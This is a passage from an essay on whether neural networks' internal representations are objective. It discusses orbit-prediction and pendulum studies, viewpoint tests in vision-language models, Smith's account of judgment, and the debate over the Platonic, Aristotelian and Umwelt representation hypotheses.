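The researchers then trained the network briefly on new tasks and examined how it generalised. A network that already represents positions, velocities and masses should need few examples to learn something that depends on them in a simple way. In one task, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of the planets in our solar system, and the network predicted the forces at the other points poorly. In a larger task, they searched for the formula that best described its predictions of the force's strength. They got a different formula for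 each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. A simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses led to Newton's law every time.

Force helps to separate the two senses of "objective" because positions alone don't determine it. Suppose two planets follow the same orbit around identical suns, but one is twice as heavy. Its sun pulls on it twice as hard, yet the planets' positions relative to their suns match at every moment, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit when the planet is this much lighter than its sun.

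A planet's successive positions determine its acceleration. If its coordinate is 10, then 12, then 13, it moves by 2 and then by 1, so its acceleration is −1 in these units. A network that correctly predicts the 13 has in effect predicted the acceleration. The network's predicted orbits therefore fit Newton's law very closely, even though the network didn't apply the law when it had to estimate forces.

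The forces in these tests depend on masses the network can't observe, so Vafa and colleagues took precautions to make the tests fair. In the first task, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of the masses. In the larger task, they supplied two force values from each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, and it did no better. The failure is therefore evidence mainly about how the network organises what it has learned about appearances, and only secondarily about hidden features of the source.

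The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term "foundation model", which it argues is meant for large models that learn from vast amounts of data and have many uses. A network that has only predicted orbits is a poor guide to such models. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The results were mostly poor. But the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so a model could have represented Newton's law well and still not applied it. These models are also no longer among the strongest.

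*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the orbit network received its data. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the network had to learn, for example, that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds in its position vectors.

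Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With two, a linear probe could read the force almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100, a probe could read the shape of the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The networks with more positions also predicted better.

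All these orbits were around the same sun, however, and the planets' masses had no effect on them. The force the probe read was therefore just acceleration, which depended only on the planet's position. The result is good evidence that a network can find Newton's regularity in observable data, but not that it represents the hidden masses.

Behaviour could distinguish the two kinds of network if something knocked a planet off course. A network that used the last two positions could follow the new orbit almost at once, while one that fitted an ellipse to 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one for a while.

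More accurate predictions don't always follow physical laws more closely. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added a component that compared bodies in pairs. This cut the error in predicted positions by about two-thirds, but the planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant, drifted more than before. Training a network to predict how its internal state for each body would change as the body moved gave better results for forces. After 25 examples of force per orbit, the average agreement between predicted and true force directions was 0.54 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.34 for a plain network, though this comes from a single training run.

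### A law that appears only after a running start

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found another way behaviour can hide what a network has learned. They fine-tuned six video generators on clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling shaken by an earthquake. The training rewarded the models only for matching the video, not for obeying any physical law.

A real pendulum takes slightly longer over wide swings than over narrow ones:

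*T* ≈ *T*₀(1 + *θ*²/16),

where *T* is the time per swing, *T*₀ is the time for very small swings and *θ* is the widest angle in radians. Between 10° and 60°, the time per swing grows by 7.1%. The training clips contained few wide swings, so this and similar effects accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement.

Five of the six models nevertheless reproduced the effect if the researchers first showed them two seconds of motion. When the models started from a still picture of the lamp held out to one side, only one did. In clips from a model called Hunyuan, a lamp released at 60° stayed frozen in mid-air. A still picture doesn't show how fast the lamp is moving, so a model has to infer that the lamp is at rest and about to fall. Anyone who tested the models only with still pictures would wrongly conclude that four of them had not learned the effect.

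### Describing a scene from another viewpoint

A person looking at a photograph can usually work out what is to the left of someone in it, from that person's point of view. This requires separating the arrangement of things from one's own view of them, which Strawson and Gareth Evans thought essential to the idea of an objective world. If an AI system could do this, it would be evidence that its representations are objective relative to appearances, because what is on someone's left doesn't depend on where the camera is.

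In *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested two small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Some questions took the camera's viewpoint, and others took the viewpoint of something in the scene. Without the image, Qwen2.5VL-7B's score fell by 14.8% on questions from the camera's viewpoint but rose by 1.1% on the others. InternVL2.5-8B showed a similar pattern. Qwen's rise may be chance, but the image evidently gave the model little or no help with questions from other viewpoints.

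Wang, Zhang and colleagues blame the captions in the training data. "The bag is to the left of the man" can mean the left of the picture or the man's own left, and captions rarely make clear which. Their remedy is to change the viewpoint outside the model. Separate programs estimate where things are in three dimensions and which way the man faces. If the man is at **o** and the bag is at **p**, the bag's position from his viewpoint is

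**p**′ = *R*ᵀ(**p** − **o**),

where the columns of *R* are the directions to his right, downwards and in front of him.

Suppose the man faces the camera from four metres away, and the bag is a metre to the left of him in the picture. In coordinates measured right, down and forward from the camera, he is at (0, 0, 4) and the bag is at (−1, 0, 4), so the bag's offset from him is (−1, 0, 0). His right is the camera's left, which is the direction (−1, 0, 0), so the bag is one metre to his right.

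The model then answers from a written list of such positions, without the image. This improved scores on other viewpoints by about 10%, so the models could answer more of these questions once they had the positions in a suitable form. But other programs separated the scene from the camera's view of it, so the improvement is evidence about the combined system and not about the model's own visual states. Results from models this small are also weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

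### When an observation contradicts a belief

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith holds that objectivity also depends on how a system responds to being wrong. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes "reckoning", the kind of calculation computers excel at, from "judgment". Judgment requires a thinker to treat the world as the standard for its representations and to give them up when they don't match it. This can mean dropping a single belief or changing the concepts used to express it.

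We can test this by giving a system information that conflicts with what it observes. In the pendulum study, the models received the length of the lamp's suspension both as a number and in the picture. The length determines how long each swing takes. Li, Wang and colleagues gave the models the same figure for every lamp, 1.134 metres, although the true lengths ranged from 0.70 to 1.76 metres. That figure implies about 2.1 seconds per swing, while the true lengths imply between 1.7 and 2.7 seconds.

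All six models generated clips in which the motion fit the picture. The lengths implied by that motion closely matched the true ones, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. A program that solved the equation of motion with a wrong length misplaced the lamp by 175 to 214 millimetres, while the best video model misplaced it by less than 40.

The models may have followed a lamp's appearance because they had learned to ignore its number, which always agreed with the appearance in training. When the researchers changed the number by enough to alter the time per swing by 17%, the time implied by the best model's clips changed by only 0.31%. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the models formed a belief based on the number and revised it when they saw the lamp.

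In another of their experiments, the models relied more on what they had learned than on what they observed. The researchers showed them two seconds of an artificial pendulum whose swings all took the same time, however wide they were, and had them continue the clip. The models mostly returned to the behaviour of real pendulums, and the artificial motion's small influence faded within six seconds. This would be sensible if the odd motion were a flaw in the recording, but the models would be wrong if the clip showed a real but unusual device.

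The taxi network faces a different obstacle, since it can correct its position while driving but not its map. A turn forced by a detour disturbs its representation of its position no more than an ordinary turn does. Beckmann and colleagues also found that it can recover after losing its place by drawing on its codes for earlier positions. But its inputs contain only a start, a destination and turns, with no token for "this street is closed", so nothing it receives can show that the map is wrong.

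Language models that use tools don't have this limitation. Suppose an agent, a language model that can open files and run programs, is told to summarise the twelve invoices in a folder, but it lists the folder and finds nine. An agent that always believed its tools would report nine, and one that always believed its instructions would look for three more or, worse, invent them. Neither agent's belief would be answerable to the folder's actual contents, because the listing, like the instructions, can be wrong.

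A better test would vary how reliable the tool is. Suppose that nine and twelve are the only possibilities, that such instructions are right 80% of the time and that the tool is right 95% of the time. The probability that there are nine invoices is then

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 83%.

If the tool is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 27%, so the agent should favour twelve or find another way to check. An agent that changed its answer at roughly the right level of tool reliability would be weighing the observation as evidence.

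The agent should also apply the correction to what it has already worked out. If it calculated an average by dividing by twelve, it has to recalculate that average. Taking in new information doesn't guarantee that it will. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and others, which found that language models can form new representations from their input and still fail to use them when they are needed.

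### Whether revision amounts to judgment

An agent that passed all these tests would still be using one input to correct another, since a folder listing is an appearance, just as an instruction is. To find out whether the agent's states are about the things themselves, we need a case in which every input is as it should be but the world is different.

In Smith's USB stick example, an agent copies a file to what it takes to be Ana's stick, but a trickster has replaced the stick with a perfect imitation. We can't reasonably expect the agent to notice, since a person wouldn't either, but we can tell it about the swap afterwards and see how it responds. If its state stood for whichever stick was in the drive, it made no mistake, because the file is on that stick. If its state stood for Ana's stick, the copy went to the wrong place, and the agent should try to get the file back, make Ana another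 copy and check what else it has written to the imitation.

Such repairs would be better evidence than an apology, which a language model could produce by imitating apologies in its training text. The agent might also have learned the repairs from stories about mix-ups. That explanation would be less plausible if the agent responded equally well to unfamiliar kinds of swap. The explanation would be weaker still if researchers could find the state that records which stick is in the drive, alter it, and see all the repairs change to match.

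Smith would probably still not be satisfied. He holds that judgment requires a thinker to care whether it is right about the world, and it is hard to see how any pattern of repairs could prove that it cares. But this requirement applies to the thinker as a whole, not to each of its representations. A person who doesn't care about being right can still be wrong about which stick is Ana's, and an agent's internal state could likewise be wrong about this even if the agent doesn't care.

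## Whether different models converge on the same representation of reality

Tests of a single network often don't show whether its states are about the world or only about the kind of input it received. It can help to compare a network that learns only from pictures with one that learns only from text. If both arrange things in the same way, the arrangement is unlikely to be a quirk of either kind of input. Both networks may reflect the structure of a common source of the pictures and text.

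Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Text and images are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on them recover what casts the shadows. The hypothesis is about the world itself, but the evidence for it comes from data such as text and images.

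### Counting shared neighbours

We can't compare an image model with a language model unit by unit, because no unit in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model treats as similar. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to one model and the pictures' captions to the other, then found each item's nearest neighbours in each model's space of activity. The score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

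score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*Aᵢ* ∩ *Bᵢ*| / *k*,

where *n* is the number of items, and *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are the *k* items closest to item *i* in each model. Here is an invented example with six items and two neighbours each:

| Item | Nearest by picture | Nearest by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine | ambulance, tomato | ambulance, bicycle | 1 |
| Ambulance | fire engine, bicycle | fire engine, bicycle | 2 |
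| Bicycle | ambulance, fire engine | ambulance, fire engine | 2 |
| Tomato | strawberry, fire engine | strawberry, cucumber | 1 |
| Strawberry | tomato, fire engine | tomato, cucumber | 1 |
| Cucumber | tomato, bicycle | tomato, strawberry | 1 |

The models share 8 of 12 neighbours, which gives a score of 0.67. But each item has only five possible neighbours, and choosing them at random would give an average score of 0.4. Because the captions fix the pairing of items in advance, a score well above chance is a real finding and not the kind of match that Newman showed we can always construct.

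Huh and colleagues measured the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that a language model and a vision model shared, using 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Chance would give a score just under 0.01. Language models that predicted text better generally scored higher with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

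"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

### What the argument for convergence assumes

Huh and colleagues also prove that certain networks would converge in an idealised world. The world consists of separate events, and an observation turns each event into a picture, a sentence or some other measurement. A network receives pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they occurred close together in time. It does this best if the product of the vectors for two observations, *a* and *b*, is

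⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)] + *c*,

where *P*(*a* | *b*) is the probability of *a* near *b*, *P*(*a*) is its overall probability and *c* is a constant. Suppose someone pours a drink in 20% of scenes overall, but in 80% of the scenes close to one with a full can. Pouring is four times as common near a full can as it is in scenes overall, so the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.4.

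The proof assumes that observations are bijective, meaning that each event corresponds to exactly one observation and vice versa. The probabilities are then the same for events, pictures and sentences. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences therefore arrive at the same similarities, which are also the similarities among the events.

Now suppose the cans are opaque, half of them are empty, and nobody pours from an empty one. A camera produces the same picture of a full can and an empty one, and 40% of these pictures occur near pouring. The ratio for the picture is 2, although it is 4 for full cans and 0 for empty ones. A network that received each can's weight from a scale could learn the correct ratios, so it would not converge with the camera's network. Two networks that relied on cameras could agree perfectly and still not distinguish full cans from empty ones.

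The step from appearances to things themselves therefore depends on the assumption that observations are bijective. If they are, different events always produce different inputs, and the two senses of "objective" cannot differ. The assumption rules out the ring of four cells, for example, because each reading there is shared by two cells.

Even with the assumption, the events in the proof don't have to be states of the world. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be just an index that links observations, such as the number 17 for the seventeenth picture and its caption. The proof works the same way in either case, so it can't show that a network represents anything beyond the links among its observations.

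*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different kinds of data align, but objects that representations can't converge on the probability distribution over events, because that distribution is not a representation. This objection is mostly about wording, since the proof does describe a representation, which is the set of vectors whose products match the logarithms. It is harder to say what that representation is about.

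Colour shows how heavily convergence can depend on a shared way of observing. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and the arrangement roughly matched those in language models and in human colour perception. But ordinary digital cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human eyes, so photographs, like text, may reflect only how colours look to people.

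Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for bijective observations. They suggest that two models can align only so far when one model's input contains less information than the other's. In support, they found that image and language models aligned better when the captions were more detailed.

### The Aristotelian correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a model's size can inflate some measures of similarity. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares the similarity of each pair of items in one model with the similarity of the same pair in the other. If each item's vector contains many numbers and there are few items, even random vectors get a positive CKA score. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models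 with 12 layers each require 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers require 2,304, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Since larger models tend to have both longer vectors and more layers, their scores can rise even when their representations are no more similar.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their pictures, found the best score over all layers, and repeated this many times. If *s* is the real score and *τ* is a threshold that shuffled scores exceed at most about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), or zero if *s* is below *τ*. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52, both have a calibrated score of about 0.17, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

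Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. As ability rose, the two models' representations increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. The researchers therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which is that networks converge on local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because representations with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

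The correction may sometimes remove too much, however. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the layers with the highest chance score largely set the threshold, even if the best real match is between other layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though these figures are rough because the family had only three sizes. But when Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, calibration didn't reverse the trend in any of four families. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question.

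The trend for shared neighbours is also less reliable than it looks. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activity values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for another model family, BLOOMZ, the trend at the middle layers changed from 0.84 to −0.92.

### How fine the agreement is

In a small collection, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. The closest picture to a red sports car might be a lorry because there are no other cars. Two models can then agree on the nearest neighbour because there is no closer match. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour in an image model may be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it may be a caption about the same make of car.

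Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more items. For one vision model and one language model, the score with ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means the models shared less than 1% of their nearest neighbours. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, the score for vision and language stayed stable.

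Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in score to the change of scale, since an item's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it as the collection grows. The fall is still informative, because copies of one language model trained from different random starting points kept almost the same score as the collection grew. Models that agree on fine distinctions can therefore pass the stricter test. Vision and language models agree on broad groupings but much less on the arrangement within them.

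Missing information in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions with the help of another AI model, alignment improved up to about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. Among 55 language models, the more recent ones did not continue the original upward trend on reasoning and knowledge tests, although they partly continued it on tests closer to predicting text.

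You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, and found that more capable models shared more links even after calibration. The agreement was much weaker when they also required the links to have similar lengths. But this network always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The result therefore adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

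### What recurs across vision models

Models could agree on broad groupings because those groupings exist in the world, or because people built the models in similar ways. Most large models learn from material that people put on the internet. Their makers reward them for making distinctions that people care about, and often use similar designs. Huh and colleagues themselves list researchers' preference for human-like systems as a possible cause of convergence.

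Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) investigated some of these causes in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They measured how similar 22,248 pictures of objects were to one another in each of 162 models, and broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, each with high values for some group of pictures, such as animals or red things. A dimension scored 1 if it reappeared perfectly in all the other models and about 0 if it matched them only by chance. The highest score was 0.54, whereas separate analyses of the same model typically agreed at about 0.84.

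People saw no pattern in 78% of the dimensions least shared across models, but in only 4% of the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% grouped objects by what they were, sometimes together with how they looked. But the dimensions found in only one model contributed about as much to that model's similarities between objects as the shared ones did.

Architecture alone can't explain the shared dimensions, because untrained networks scored close to zero and trained networks with different designs did not differ significantly. The training task had a clearer effect. Among networks with the same design and training pictures, those trained to classify objects or scenes shared more dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. A network trained only on faces also shared fewer dimensions than similar networks trained on varied objects. Some of these comparisons involved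 only a few models, so a factor could still matter even if its effect was not significant. Neither size nor accuracy at classifying images predicted how many dimensions a model shared, which is some evidence against the claim that better models converge.

Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in monkeys' visual brain areas and people's judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. Mahner and colleagues suggest that the shared dimensions reflect the visual world itself, which shapes both brains and networks. But they acknowledge that their models are mostly suited to tasks that people find useful. Of the nine models they examined that had been further trained to match human judgments, eight had become more like the other models. That would make sense if people represent the world well, but also if the other models already reflected human interests.

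Vision networks don't seem to need detailed human categories to develop human-like representations. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into a few broad groups instead of the usual 1,000 categories. With as few as eight groups, which give a network at most three bits of information about each picture, the networks matched brain activity at least as well as those trained on 1,000 categories. They also matched human judgments of similarity better than any other model tested. Networks trained on groups based on raw pixel values matched brain activity less well than an untrained network.

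Mehta and Bonner took most of their groups from existing networks, some of which had learned from human labels or captions. Groups from a network trained without labels gave similar results, but people had still taken and selected the photographs. A broad division such as the one between living and non-living things is both a human category and a real difference, so we can't tell from these experiments which explains the agreement.

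### Different worlds for different systems

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't, but they don't see red. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, extend this idea to artificial networks. On their view, a system represents the part of the world it has to deal with, given its senses, goals and resources. For a network, these include its training data, objective and architecture. Systems develop similar representations where these conditions overlap, and current networks may resemble one another because they share a human-centred Umwelt.

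The Platonic hypothesis suggests that differences between capable models are mostly errors that will shrink as the models improve. Bosch and colleagues expect many differences to be systematic and useful. They point to differences between species, and to vision networks that rely more on texture than people do. They also compare a network that recognises dog breeds with one that detects tumours, but this is weak evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues restrict to systems that perform many tasks. The persistent difference between vision and language models is better evidence, since many of these models are trained for general use.

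Bosch and colleagues favour judging representations by how useful they are to a system instead of how faithfully they copy reality. But states that serve different needs can still be right or wrong about the same world. A road map and a geological map of the same county may treat different places as alike, yet both can be accurate. A bee whose internal state marks nectar in an empty flower is wrong about that flower, even if no other species represents flowers that way. So representations can be objective relative to things themselves even if different systems don't converge on them.

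### Whether agreement shows what the states are about

Agreement between models isn't enough for objectivity either. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, without an account of content, agreement shows only that models develop similar useful structures. The same problem arises with the frog's cell that fires for both flies and bees. If two models both placed dim pictures of horses among the dogs, the pictures' neighbours would match perfectly across the models, whether both models had mistaken horses for dogs or correctly represented "dog or dimly lit horse".

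The Aristotelian correction addresses a different problem, although Landau and Keren see it as a practical example of this one. Shuffling captions tests whether two models agree more than chance would predict. Even agreement far above chance leaves open what the models' states represent. To settle that, Landau and Keren recommend studying what the states do within each model and how they contribute to success, as functional accounts of content require.

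A realist can accept this and still ask why networks trained on such different inputs agree. Pixels and letters have almost nothing in common, so something must make the same groupings useful for both. If the networks agree because they face similar constraints, the world is still part of the explanation, because it produces many of those constraints. People decide to photograph birds and write about them, but birds would have wings and lay eggs anyway. Bosch and colleagues themselves note that sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal solid obstacles, and the obvious explanation is that the obstacles are there.

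Agreement between models trained on different kinds of input is the best evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, much as independent reports of a storm are evidence that it happened. But it supports a more modest claim than convergence on a single model of reality, because it covers only features that show up in several kinds of input. The evidence is also weaker where people create the groupings. Dogs and goldfish may be close together in text because both are pets, and photographs taken in homes could reinforce the connection.

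Bosch and colleagues propose comparing networks whose data, tasks and designs differ much more from human ones. For example, researchers could train one network on sonar recordings of a seabed and another on chemical samples from the same places, both without human labels. If the two networks grouped the places the same way, shared human categories would be a poor explanation for the match.
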